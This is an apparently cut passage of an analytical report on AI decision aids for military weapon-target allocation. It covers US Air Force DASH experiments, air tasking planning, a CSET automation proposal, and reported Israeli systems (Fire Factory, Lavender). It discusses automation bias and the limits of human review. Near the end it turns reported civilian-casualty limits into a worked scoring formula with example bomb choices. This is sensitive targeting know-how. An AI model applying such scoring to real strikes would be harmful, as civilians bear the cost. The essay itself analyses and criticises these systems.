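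The estimate that one change would have raised valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90% suggests that a single fault caused at least two-thirds of the errors. Errors with a common cause tend to occur together. If the fault involved weather, the tool might make almost no mistakes on a clear day but put unsuitable weapons at the top of every list on an overcast one. An officer who rejected the first option would then find the same problem in the second.

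Breaking Defense describes the errors as subtle and notes that such errors take more expertise to catch. An officer can reject a tank proposed for an air mission without any training, but has to know how the infrared missile finds its target and the sky conditions over that target to reject the missile.

### Three hundred options per problem

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in one hour, or about 300 options per problem. An officer reviewing one tool's output at that pace would have three minutes for each problem. At 20 seconds per option, the officer could read nine options, or about 3% of them.

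The order of the list therefore determines what the officer sees. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the tools ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent and the evolving situation. Commander's intent is a statement in words of what an operation should achieve, such as destroying missile launchers quickly while keeping tanker aircraft out of danger. Ranking 300 options by that intent requires a number for how many minutes of delay are acceptable for a given reduction in the danger to the tankers. The statement doesn't include that number, so a programmer or the software has to supply it.

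A long list of options can also contain few real alternatives. Ten suitable aircraft, five weapons and six ways of arranging support combine into 300 packages. If one aircraft suits the task slightly better than the rest, the top nine options an officer sees could all use it and differ only in the weapon or the tanker. A program can avoid this by grouping similar options or requiring variety at the top of the list, but the public accounts contain no information on whether the tools did either.

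Even so, producing hundreds of options can be useful if the ranking is good. A crew that thinks of only three may miss the best one, especially when it belongs to another service. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger, another battle manager, told DefenseScoop that he would automatically think of a reconnaissance aircraft for a certain task when a satellite might do it without putting anyone in danger. He valued the software for suggesting options he would not have thought of. But he also said that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' weapons. Without that training, he would have the most trouble checking the suggestions that were new to him.

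Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who was responsible for the Air Force's command-and-control programs, proposed keeping the software's tasks narrow. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he argued that people can check an answer if they already have a fair idea of what it should look like. Later experiments gave the software larger tasks instead.

### From a weapon to a course of action in DASH 3

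In DASH 3, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel worked with tools that generated whole courses of action. In Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Ohlund illustrates the difference with the example of a bomber that might approach its target from several directions. Each route has its own risks and may need different help, such as refuelling, reconnaissance, a cyber operation or attacks on air defences. The software had to combine these in a workable order and account for fuel, time and risk.

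The program met most of the textbook requirements for planning. It had a set of possible actions and searched for sequences that met a goal supplied by someone else. It also had some basis for predicting results, because the briefing material included each weapon's probability of defeating a given target, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. It looked ahead at least as far as the end of the mission. Neither account reports whether it would hold back a weapon for a target that might appear tomorrow.

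The tools generated courses of action in less than a minute and were up to 90% faster than traditional methods. People typically took around 19 minutes. Viable and tactically valid options made up 97% of the best tool's courses of action, compared with 48% of people's.

The comparison favours the software because it sets the best tool against typical human performance. The Air Force did not release the other six teams' scores. If the seven tools had scored 97%, 85%, 75%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 40%, for example, their average would be 68%, and the lead over people would shrink from 49 percentage points to 20. The best human crew may also have done much better than 48%.

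Ohlund himself gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution. The Air Force had deliberately chosen problems outside the crews' normal training, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews were used to classified networks with real performance data, but here they had unclassified approximations. Under pressure, they forgot or misremembered parts of the roughly 20 pages of documents they had received beforehand.

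The software worked from the same documents, but the company with the best tool had first put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the program could use. Some of the 97% is therefore due to people who had time to interpret the guidance before the simulated battle began. In a real operation, somebody would have to repeat that work whenever the guidance changed, and a mistake would affect every course of action that followed.

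The test included little weather because the simulation could not fully represent it. Staff introduced its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. A program can easily handle a closed airfield by removing some aircraft from its list, but to handle cloud over a target it needs data on which weapons work through cloud. The high score in DASH 3 is therefore weak evidence that anyone had fixed the fault Claude described after DASH 2.

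Ohlund also said that his team had observed no hallucinations, meaning outputs in which an AI system invents or garbles information. A tool can have no hallucinations and still recommend weapons that will miss. Recommending an infrared missile for use in cloud, for example, may not count as a hallucination, because the missile exists, its listed range may be correct, and the proposal reads sensibly.

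Even with these reservations, 97% is a strong result for two weeks of work on unfamiliar problems. It is good evidence that software can assemble a plausible course of action, but much weaker evidence that such a tool would outperform an experienced staff on its usual work. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use. In the Air Force's model, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out.

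### Linking the tools in 2026

In Capstone 2025, a separate and broader experiment, the Air Force limited the available aircraft and weapons, closed air bases, and added weather and more threats, as DefenseScoop reported in *Air Force Capstone tests AI joint integration for battle management* (2025). One part tested tools for changing missions when something unexpected happened.

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the functions from the three DASH experiments into one workflow at an event called MASH (the M stands for "multi"). Six companies and one military team again wrote the software, and about 100 personnel took part, according to *Savaş alanında kararları yapay zeka mı verecek?*, an article in the Turkish business newspaper Ekonomim. Space Force personnel worked alongside the Air Force crews as operators for the first time.

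The three functions ran in sequence, and different companies could supply each one. Henley defines them in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*:

1. "Perceive actionable entity" recommends what actions are possible against a target.
2. "Match effector" takes one desired effect, ranks the capabilities or sets of capabilities best suited to it, and then repeats this for each of the other effects.
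3. "Generate battle COAs" takes the top match, adds the supporting forces it needs throughout the operation, and then repeats this for the next match on the list.

If the first tool leaves out jamming as an option against a radar, the second tool never searches for a jammer, and the commander doesn't learn that jamming was possible. Errors can also build up along the chain. If each tool were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time.

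The definitions suggest that the software still did not assign weapons to targets jointly. It ranked capabilities for one effect and built support around one match, then repeated the process for the next effect. Two courses of action can each be viable on their own but need the same tanker at the same hour. Both would count as successes under a viability score for single options, like the 97% in DASH 3. Software could check for such conflicts later, but the three functions don't include such a check.

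Working faster makes such conflicts more likely. Capt. Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier. With the tool, it completed five or six. Six taskings form 15 pairs. If each pair independently had a 5% chance of needing the same scarce aircraft, the chance of at least one conflict would be about 54%. A crew that finishes one tasking before starting the next would normally know what it had already used.

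Sochia's figures come from one officer's estimate. His team had also practiced for a week by then, so the tool may not account for all of the improvement. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis was still under way and that early trends strongly resembled the previous results. Neither he nor Henley said what share of the options in MASH were viable.

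An Air Force battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation but can prepare the options for a general who does. Ohlund wants the software to consider every possible combination, so that the right commander receives "the highest quality menu of decisions". The general then chooses from options that the software has ranked and the battle manager has decided to pass on.

In another DASH in July 2026, the software again recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action, according to Henley's U.S. Air Force release, *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. A Space Force officer led the crew. The scenarios included geographic and supply problems, and the rules of engagement changed during the simulation. Analysts recorded runs with and without the companies' tools and showed the crews and programmers the results in real time. The release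 gives no figures for speed or validity.

Ohlund said the experiment focused on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what an opponent does. A program that used game theory to allocate weapons would account for how the enemy might respond to each allocation. It could, for example, keep some interceptors hidden because firing them would reveal their positions. But Ohlund's explanation is about the crews, who faced ambiguous problems and had to weigh trade-offs, and it doesn't show that the software predicted the enemy's moves.

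### Whether people catch a bad recommendation

All these experiments rely on a person to reject bad options. The main threat to that safeguard is automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice without enough independent checking. People may accept a wrong recommendation, or overlook a problem because the computer gave no warning. Patriot operators faced a similar difficulty with a system that was nearly always right.

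Long before DASH, the engineer M. L. Cummings studied people who supervised computed allocations. Much of her early work concerned the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that US Navy ships and submarines launch at land targets. Before a launch, planners match missiles with missions, which is a form of weapon-target assignment. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support System*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues examined how people did this with software. Their main hypothesis was that people under time pressure rely more on automation to cope with the added workload.

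The participants included eight undergraduates and eight graduate students or professionals. Each received $10 for an hour, and the best performer could win a $60 gift certificate, which gave everyone an incentive to look for the best possible allocation. In the low-time-pressure condition, they had five minutes for the matching task, which pilot tests had shown to be comfortable. The high-time-pressure condition started the same way.

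People under time pressure can have good reason to rely more on software. If a rushed person would find a good allocation half the time and the software finds one nine times out of ten, following the software is sensible. Reliance becomes a bias when people follow the software even though the information in front of them shows that it is wrong. To measure this bias, researchers have to include wrong recommendations on purpose and count how often people accept them.

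A newer version of the missile, the Tactical Tomahawk, added a second allocation problem. Controllers can redirect it in flight, so when a new target appears, someone has to decide which missile to divert and which original target to give up. Cummings describes an experimental display for this task. A map showed all the missiles and targets, and a time bar showed when each missile would arrive and how long its fuel would last. Another part of the screen supported the retargeting decision.

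Controllers could use the display to check a recommendation. If the software proposed diverting a missile that would run out of fuel before reaching the new target, a controller could see this on the time bar. But checking took time while other missiles also needed attention. In a trial of a simple decision aid for the same kind of work, more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance, and the results suggested a potential for automation bias.

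Research on military users has lagged behind the tools, and few behavioural studies have examined automation bias in these users. DASH could supply some of the missing evidence. In DASH 2, specialists from the Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on the crews' performance, workload and teamwork, and the July 2026 experiment compared runs with and without software. But the Air Force's releases do not include how often crews accepted an invalid option, the figure most relevant to automation bias.

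First Lt. Ashley Nguyen told Henley that she had been sceptical before DASH 3, but that the software increased her trust by producing some "80% solutions", which were imperfect but a good start. That seems a healthy reaction, since she expected to finish the work herself. Operators can also trust software too little. The War Zone describes a Pentagon test in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him.

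Growing trust does the most damage when a tool's reliability suddenly falls. Suppose 70% of a tool's recommendations are valid and a wary officer catches half of the bad ones, so 15 in every 100 recommendations are bad and get through. With a better tool, whose recommendations are 97% valid, the officer becomes less careful and catches only one bad recommendation in ten, but the number that get through still falls to about three. Then cloud moves in, the tool has no weather data, and only 60% of its recommendations are valid. The officer, still checking as lightly, lets through 36 of the 40 bad ones, while the wary officer would have let through 20.

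## The daily air tasking plan and proposals to automate its allocation stage

The DASH tools worked on one task at a time. An air operations center, the headquarters that runs an air campaign, must fit hundreds of targets into a single day, and the missions against them share aircraft, crews, airspace and tankers. Staff take about three days to plan one day of flying. Late in that work, they allot the available aircraft and weapons to missions, producing what the military calls the Master Air Attack Plan. Automating this step would be the clearest test of whether a tool that matches weapons to targets is planning.

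### From guidance to orders in 72 hours

The 72-hour timeline dates from the Vietnam War. It still appears in joint doctrine and in the U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN13-1AOCV3* (2024), a manual for running these centers. Staff finish four main documents before the flying day begins:

| Hours before the day begins | Document | What it fixes | Who prepares and approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Air Operations Directive | The day's objectives, tasks and priorities | Strategy staff write it for the air component commander |
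| 36 | Joint integrated prioritized target list | The targets, in order of priority | Targeting staff draft it, the chief of combat plans approves the draft, and the joint force commander approves the list |
| 24 | Master Air Attack Plan | Which aircraft and weapons go to each target, when, and with what support | A planning team drafts it and the air component commander approves it |
| 12 | Air Tasking Order | Call signs, times, radio frequencies and refuelling for every mission | A production team turns the approved plan into orders |

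The joint force commander also approves the apportionment, which sets how much of the air effort goes to each kind of work, such as attacking air defences or supporting troops. The Air Tasking Order is accompanied by the Airspace Control Order, which sets out corridors, altitudes and restricted areas, and the Special Instructions, which cover procedures that crews have to read for themselves.

Weaponeering and allocation overlap with the stages on either side and run from 48 to 18 hours before the day begins. Planners rarely know exactly what will be available by then. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, squadrons therefore commonly promise a set number of sorties (flights by one aircraft) with a general-purpose load of weapons. Planners match targets to these sorties and leave the detailed mission planning to the squadron. If a target needs an unusual weapon, the planners and the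 squadron have to work out a new load or give the target to another unit.

At any time, a center has five tasking orders at different stages of planning, execution and assessment. Suppose each flying day starts at midnight and the enemy shoots down a tanker at noon on Monday. Staff are then issuing Tuesday's Air Tasking Order, completing Wednesday's target list and finishing Thursday's directive, all of which may rely on the lost tanker.

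### What the allocation stage decides

The U.S. Air Force defines the Master Air Attack Plan as the air component commander's "time-phased" scheme of manoeuvre for the day. It sets the order of the attacks and the support each one gets from tankers, jammers and escorts. Planners can't always fit in every target, so they send the targeting chief a list of "unserviced" targets, those left without a mission. The targeting staff use this list to prepare later target lists. Allocation therefore determines which approved targets the force leaves alone that day, as well as when it strikes the others.

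In their July 2026 study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose software that would draft the Master Air Attack Plan. They say it does not exist, though some of its parts may be in development. People would supply a prioritized target list, a mission package for each target, and the available aircraft, weapons and crews. The software would allocate and schedule these, then write the Air Tasking Order and its companion documents. Conventional scheduling algorithms would do the allocation. Language models would be used only for narrow tasks, such as preparing versions of the documents that the United States can release to its allies.

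Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call such tools "ideally suited" to allocation and expect them to produce a draft in minutes, which people might then review and revise in a few hours. Allocation now takes 12 to 18 hours, according to their reading of a 2005 thesis, Conner, Lambertson and Roberson's *Analyzing the Air Operations Center (AOC) Air Tasking Order (ATO) Process*. They checked the thesis against the Air Force's 2024 manual and found the process and timeline about the same. Their estimate for the proposed software is a forecast, since nobody has timed a staff using it. They do not estimate how much it would shorten the whole 72-hour cycle.

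They are much less optimistic about weaponeering, which they think software is unlikely to do reliably. The right weapon depends on the intended effect as well as the target. Closing a building for a week, making it permanently unusable and destroying what is inside it may call for different bombs. Planners must also consider collateral damage limits and how the aircraft will approach. In the proposal, software would gather the information for these decisions and experienced people would make them.

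It may be hard to keep allocation separate from weaponeering. Suppose planners have chosen a penetrating bomb for a bunker, but the only aircraft free at the right time carries ordinary bombs. An allocation program can leave the bunker unassigned or ask a person for an alternative. It could also check a table to see whether two ordinary bombs would do, but then it is making a weaponeering decision. If it asks a person about every substitution, it saves much less time.

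The study does not specify an objective function either. Suppose the remaining tanker fuel is enough for one distant mission against a target worth 10 or two nearer missions against targets worth 4 each. A program that maximizes the number of missions flown picks the two nearer ones, while one that maximizes target value picks the distant one. Only the program that maximizes target value would fully pass the first planning test, because it would compare plans by what the flying is supposed to achieve rather than by how much flying they contain.

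### The missing data

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider getting access to data a bigger obstacle than writing the software. Targeting staff have done much of their work in spreadsheets and slides, with different copies at different headquarters. Information about aircraft and crews often stays in the squadrons, which treat it as their own administrative records.

In one example, a target needs four long-range missiles of a type that only qualified crews may use. The software finds a squadron with two available pilots and two suitable aircraft, each able to carry two of the missiles. If the database doesn't include the pilots' qualifications, the software cannot determine whether they may fly the mission, and somebody has to ask the squadron.

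Small errors in the data add up over a day. If each of 200 missions has a 2% chance of depending on a wrong entry, an average of four will be impossible as planned. Repairing these can disrupt others, because a replacement aircraft may have to come from another mission.

### One late target

Staff lock the target list 36 hours before the day begins, and additions are hard to make after that. Centers keep a few aircraft on call for dynamic targeting, but not enough for dozens of targets that suddenly become urgent. One of the CSET authors saw this repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks, the American commander in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, who had to wait three or four days for strikes on targets his staff had already prepared.

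A plan with only three aircraft shows why late changes are difficult. Suppose the targets are a fuel depot worth 6, a bridge worth 5 and a radar worth 4, and assume every mission succeeds. There is one tanker, which can carry out two refuellings during the day. No aircraft can reach the depot without refuelling. Aircraft 1 and 2 also need to refuel to reach the bridge, but aircraft 3 has a longer range and doesn't. All three can reach the radar without refuelling.

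The approved plan sends aircraft 1 to the depot, aircraft 2 to the bridge and aircraft 3 to the radar. Aircraft 1 and 2 each refuel once. Twenty hours before the day begins, a drone finds a missile launcher with a value of 9. Only aircraft 1 carries a suitable weapon, and it would have to refuel on the way to the launcher and again on the way back.

| Plan | Aircraft 1 | Aircraft 2 | Aircraft 3 | Total value |
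|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved plan | Depot | Bridge | Radar | 15 |
| Launcher added, nothing else changed | Launcher | No mission | Radar | 13 |
| Whole plan recomputed | Launcher | Radar | Bridge | 18 |

Striking the launcher requires the aircraft assigned to the depot and the tanker fuel assigned to the bridge. Although the launcher is the most valuable target of the day, adding it without changing anything else lowers the total by 2. Recomputing the whole plan keeps the bridge in the plan and raises the total to 18, but it also gives every aircraft a new target, even though nothing about the bridge or the radar has changed.

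A person can work out the knock-on changes for three aircraft. With hundreds of missions, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write, planners cannot follow them all in the time available except in the simplest cases. Software could do so quickly and offer the planners several revised plans. This is a strong argument for the proposal, and such a program would clearly pass the second planning test, which is whether it trades targets off against each other.

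It would also be hard to review such a plan one line at a time. Sending aircraft 2 to the radar looks pointless unless the reviewer knows that aircraft 3, which was already going there, is now needed at the bridge. The new plan also has no line showing that the depot has been dropped as a target. A useful display would list the dropped targets first, then show which change led to which.

Changing the missions means new briefings for three crews, and ground crews may have to reload the aircraft. If planners subtract more than 1 point for each changed mission, the approved plan scores higher than the recomputed one, and they have to leave the launcher for later. Someone has to set this penalty, because without it the program's score doesn't reflect how many missions change.

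The planners could also have prepared for a late target by sending aircraft 1 to the depot, aircraft 2 to the radar and aircraft 3 to the bridge. This plan also scores 15 but uses only one refuelling. When the launcher appears, aircraft 1 can switch to it and use both refuellings, while the other two missions go ahead unchanged. The day before, a program that only adds up target values would rank the two plans equally. To rank this one higher, it would have to assign a value to spare tanker fuel, as it would to an interceptor held in reserve.

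Who can approve such a change depends on when it is made. Before the flying day, the team that wrote the Master Air Attack Plan settles changes to it. According to the U.S. Air Force, on the day the chief of combat operations approves changes to the Air Tasking Order and may have to consult the air component commander directly, especially if a change departs, or appears to depart, from the commander's guidance. Abandoning the depot might count as such a departure, but the chief can raise it only if the revised plan shows that the depot has been abandoned.

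### How far the delivery comparison holds

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco draw much of their confidence from a comparison with parcel delivery, in which bases are like warehouses, weapons like parcels, aircraft like vans and targets like addresses. Delivery firms also revise their schedules as urgent parcels arrive.

Much of the comparison with delivery scheduling holds. An aircraft, like a van, has a limited load and range and needs a qualified operator. A strike that must happen before a ground attack has a time window, like a parcel due by noon. Tankers complicate the problem because they move and have schedules of their own, but a program can still treat them as limited resources with places and times. For a fixed list of missions with fixed requirements, the comparison is good evidence that software can produce a workable schedule.

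But an air tasking plan, unlike a parcel route, has to account for an enemy. Suppose the enemy has one mobile missile battery and can guard either of two corridors, and an aircraft flying through the guarded corridor has a 10% chance of being shot down. If a routing program always picks the slightly shorter corridor, the enemy soon learns to put the battery there, and the risk becomes 10%. Choosing between the corridors at random, with equal odds, reduces the risk to 5% wherever the battery is. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that UPS doesn't deliver in contested areas, but they make the point about ammunition trucks and refer to Army research on routes for ground vehicles.

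One strike can also change the danger of the next. Suppose an attack on a radar has an 80% chance of success, and each bomber that follows has a 1% risk of being lost if the attack succeeds and a 20% risk if it fails. Each bomber's average risk is 4.8%, but a program that treats the radar as destroyed once the attack is scheduled would put it at 1%. The program would need a second plan for the bombers in case the attack failed.

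Targets have no common measure of value, whereas a delivery firm can measure the cost of a late parcel in refunds and lost customers. A land commander may want a bridge destroyed to stop enemy reinforcements, while the air component commander wants a radar destroyed to protect aircraft. When the components disagree over nominations, the chief of combat plans arbitrates, and the result is an order of priority. Converting that order into target values could reopen the disagreement or settle it without the commanders noticing.

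A failed delivery usually means a lost or late parcel at worst, but a strike can kill people who live or work near the target, and the number at risk may depend on the schedule. Suppose planners approve an attack on an office at 2 a.m., when it is empty. If a target added late takes the tanker, the program might find another tanker at 10 a.m., when 40 people are inside. A program that considered only timing would treat this as an eight-hour delay. To account for the people inside, it would have to estimate the harm again for the new time, or treat 2 a.m. as a hard limit and drop the strike if it could not meet it.

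Better software might also prevent some civilian harm. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that staff may move a target to the no-strike list while someone at another headquarters is still using an old target list. A shared, current database would make that error less likely. They conclude that the net effect on civilians will depend largely on how well leaders build and oversee the system.

The vans nearly always come back in the evening, but aircraft may not. If a force flies each of its 100 aircraft twice a day and loses 1% per sortie, it has about 82 left after ten days. At a 2% loss rate, it has about 67. A program that plans each day separately might produce a plan with the higher loss rate for slightly better results that day, leaving planners fewer aircraft for every day that followed. A program that schedules a whole day but ignores the next one therefore only half meets the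 third planning test.

### From the Intelligent Pairing Assistant to KRADOS

Air Force planners have used software for parts of this work for decades. The Theater Battle Management Core System, which Lockheed Martin developed in the late 1990s, produces the tasking order and its companion documents from the Master Air Attack Plan. Planners can build the plan itself in the Master Air Attack Plan Toolkit, where they view missions on maps and timelines and drag them into place.

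*Deploying an Intelligent Pairing Assistant for Air Operation Centers*, by Ludwig, Presnell and colleagues, describes an add-on for this toolkit that recommended pairings of reconnaissance requests with aircraft, rather than weapons with targets. The assistant looks for an aircraft that is already due to fly nearby. Suppose someone wants pictures of a bridge between 2 and 3 p.m. For each stretch of a planned route, say from point A to B, the assistant calculates when the aircraft would reach the bridge if it flew there from A before continuing to B. It checks that the aircraft would arrive within that hour and has enough fuel, then calculates how many minutes the detour adds.

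The assistant used if-then rules that experienced planners had helped to write. The planners agreed on what information it should show but not on which mission was best. Ludwig and colleagues, who observe that "planning is very much an art form", compromised by sorting missions by sensor, then fuel, then added minutes, though users could change the order. Most of the planners wanted to add a detour only after the aircraft had finished its main task, so that became the default.

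Three of the software company's own experts then reviewed the assistant. They asked for it to run faster and show only the best few options. They also wanted to remove the sensor column, partly because staff did not always enter sensor data reliably. More than a decade later, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found the same kind of problem with data on aircraft and crews.

The assistant passes part of the first planning test because it predicts arrival times and fuel use, but it ranks aircraft for only one request at a time. It could list the same aircraft first for two requests even if that aircraft had fuel for only one detour. After changes, the assistant received high marks in a test at Langley Air Force Base, where planners said it helped them find suitable missions faster. Ludwig and colleagues give no figures for the time saved or the quality of the pairings. In their paper, which the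 Air Force cleared for release in January 2013, they expected the assistant to be part of the toolkit's next version.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list the assistant among the tools they found in public sources, and they do not claim the list is complete. As far as they know, only one of the newer tools, KRADOS, works with live data in real air operations centers. KRADOS is a cloud-based suite from the Air Force's Kessel Run software team that is meant to replace the Theater Battle Management Core System. The center responsible for air operations in the Middle East first used it operationally in 2021, and selected centers now have it. Other tools on the list include AOC-Anywhere, which is for connecting experimental programs to live data, and ARTIV, an AI tool for planning airlift. None of these tools appears to manage the whole air tasking cycle.

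## Israel's Fire Factory and Lavender

According to Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023), the Israeli military used one AI tool to recommend targets for airstrikes and another, Fire Factory, to assemble the raids. Fire Factory used data about targets the military had approved to calculate munition loads, prioritize the targets, assign thousands of them to aircraft and drones, and propose a schedule. Israeli officials were describing something close to software that drafts a whole air attack plan. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote in 2026 that such software did not yet exist.

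Of the systems in the public record, Fire Factory comes closest to joint assignment with timing. Maven's recommender and the DASH tools ranked weapons for one target or task at a time. A program that puts thousands of targets on one schedule has to track what it has already used, because an aircraft can't be in two places at once. The munitions loaded for one target also limit what the aircraft can do about the others. For example, an aircraft that takes off with two heavy bombs cannot attack four small targets.

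The description would also fit a much simpler program. A greedy method, which gives the most important target the best free aircraft and then moves on to the next target, could also produce a complete schedule. The Israeli military has not published an objective function for Fire Factory. "Prioritize" could mean that the program works out an order of importance or applies one set by officers. Calculating munition loads might be weaponeering, or it might only mean adding up the bombs after people have chosen the weapons for each target.

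Fire Factory therefore looks ahead, at least within one raid, and probably trades targets off against each other. It is unknown whether it compares plans by their predicted results.

According to The Japan Times (2023), an Israeli official said that operators vet and approve both the individual targets and the raid plans. Inquirer Technology's *Israel uses AI to facilitate military operations* (2023) quotes an officer, Col. Uri, who said that work that used to take hours now took minutes, plus a few more minutes for human review. If a plan contains 200 attacks and the review takes five minutes, the reviewer has 1.5 seconds on average for each attack. That may be enough time to notice an obvious clash, but not to consider whether another aircraft would suit each target better. The targets may have had a longer review before they reached Fire Factory.

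### Conflicting accounts of Fire Factory

The list of functions and the account of human review come from Israeli officials. Other details have weaker support. Sylvia (2025) writes that Israel first used Fire Factory in combat during the 2021 operations against Gaza, but no official statement appears to confirm this.

Accounts also differ on what data the program uses. Ynet's *IDF uses AI in airstrikes, report* retells the Bloomberg story but says the program examines previous attacks instead of approved targets. Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), by four legal scholars, mentions historical data about previously authorized targets. A program that works from a list of approved targets schedules strikes that officers have already chosen. One that learns from past attacks might also copy the habits of past planners. If they usually used a certain bomb on a certain kind of house,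 the program could recommend the same bomb even if nobody had written a rule for it.

The Lieber Institute article places Fire Factory in phases 2 and 3 of the targeting cycle, target development and capabilities analysis, but assigning targets to aircraft and proposing times belong to phase 4 in American doctrine. One of the four scholars, Tal Mimran, describes the program differently in AFCEA's *Targeting Tomorrow*, as sorting information into categories. The law journal *JUSTICE* describes it as proposing potential targets, a function Bloomberg attributes to the other tool. Bloomberg's version deserves the most weight because it rests on officials' statements. However, it only summarizes a few functions, and nobody has published a demonstration like the one Stanley gave of Maven.

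### Cheaper bombs for junior militants

The public knows more about the rules for Israeli strikes in Gaza than about the software that scheduled them. In April 2024, the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published *‘Lavender’*, Yuval Abraham's investigation of a program that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the army had relied heavily on the program in the first weeks of the war, when it marked as many as 37,000 people, according to the version of the investigation in Dawn.

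One of the two reported rules about allocation was a preference for unguided bombs against junior militants. These bombs can bring down a whole building on the people inside. An officer identified as C. told Abraham, "You don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people", and added that such bombs were in short supply. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) wrote that the purpose was to save the guided bombs for more senior men. In a follow-up, +972 Magazine reported that one intelligence officer called the low-ranking men "garbage targets".

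The Israeli military, the IDF, replied in a statement to The Guardian that it chooses munitions for operational and humanitarian reasons, considering the target's structure and surroundings, nearby infrastructure and possible effects on civilians. It described unguided bombs as standard weapons in developed militaries and said onboard computers calculate the release point to make them precise. It added that a "clear majority" of the munitions it used in strikes were precision-guided.

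That majority is consistent with the claim about junior militants, because if 700 of every 1,000 bombs were guided, the other 300 could all have fallen on junior militants' homes. The statement doesn't mention price or stocks, although "operational" considerations could include both.

### The limit on civilian deaths

The other reported rule set how many civilian deaths the army would accept. In a passage quoted by Common Dreams, two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the rule permitted killing up to 15 or 20 civilians for every junior operative Lavender marked. For senior Hamas leaders, the number rose into the hundreds, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

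In its reply, the IDF denied making such assessments by category. It said that its procedures require a separate assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target, and that it does not strike when the harm would be excessive. It rejected outright the claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. It also said that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack.

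Whether Lavender was a database or something more matters a great deal for how the army identified people, but much less for allocation. A rule that depends on rank only needs a record of each person's rank, which a database can supply. A general limit is also compatible with separate assessments, because the limit can determine which strikes an officer may consider, while the assessment determines which of those go ahead. Outsiders cannot establish how much care officers took over each assessment. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to outsiders.

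Later reporting supports the existence of a much higher limit. For *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), New York Times reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. The investigation describes an order, issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, that let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 people in each airstrike. *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (Reuters, 2024) adds that this authority covered a wide range of military targets.

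According to The Forward, the military told the New York Times that it had changed its rules of engagement but had consistently used lawful means and methods. This is compatible with its earlier statement to The Guardian that its legal policy had not changed, because that part of the statement was about who counts as a lawful target.

Mimran, who used to advise the Israeli military on law, also linked the limit to rank. In an NZ Herald report, he said the accepted number in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level militant, and in the Gaza war it had grown to about 15 for a low-level one. His account carries some weight because, two months before Abraham's investigation, he and his co-authors had argued that much criticism of Israel's military AI rested on misunderstandings.

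Airwars, a London conflict monitor, documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. That fits a limit of 15 or 20 but doesn't prove there was one, because some of the dead may have been fighters, and officers may have expected fewer deaths than the strikes caused.

The effect of a limit also depends on the estimate that officers compare with it. Two people told reporters that the Israeli military used software that combined drone footage with mobile phone signals to estimate the number of civilians in an area, according to the NZ Herald. Fortune (2024) relays claims by Abraham's sources that some systems often misjudged how many other people were in a building. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

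### The rules as settings in a formula

No public evidence connects Lavender to Fire Factory or shows that any program contained these rules. Officers may have applied them by hand, and neither the code nor the logs are public. But the reported rules can be written as a simple scoring formula, which shows what they would do if a program or a staff applied them consistently:

$$\text{score}_{jm}=p_{jm}V_{r(j)}-c_m \qquad \text{allowed only if } h_{jm}\le L_{r(j)}$$

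Here $p_{jm}$ is the kill probability of munition $m$ against target $j$, and $h_{jm}$ is the average number of civilians the attack would kill. Target $j$ has rank $r(j)$, and each rank has a target value $V$ and a limit $L$ on civilian deaths. Each munition has a cost $c_m$. Policy fixes the values, costs and limits once, in three short tables. Staff or software then estimate $p$ and $h$ for each of thousands of attacks.

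The preference for unguided bombs can follow from the values and costs without a separate rule. Suppose a bomb's score is its kill probability times the target's value, minus the bomb's cost. A guided bomb has a kill probability of 0.9 and costs 3 points, while an unguided one has a kill probability of 0.7 and costs 0.5. Against a junior militant with a value of 5, the guided bomb scores 1.5 and the unguided one 3. Against a commander with a value of 50, they score 42 and 34.5. The unguided bomb scores higher for any value below 12.5. If a shortage raised the cost of a guided bomb to 5, that threshold would rise to 22.5, and the unguided bomb would score higher against more people.

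Now suppose there are three houses with one junior militant in each. An unguided bomb would kill an average of 2 civilians at house A, 9 at house B and 18 at house C. A guided bomb would kill 1, 4 and 8. There are enough bombs of both kinds, and for each house the program picks the permitted attack with the highest score:

| Limit per attack | House A | House B | House C | Expected militants killed | Expected civilian deaths |
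|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Unguided | Guided | No attack | 1.6 | 6 |
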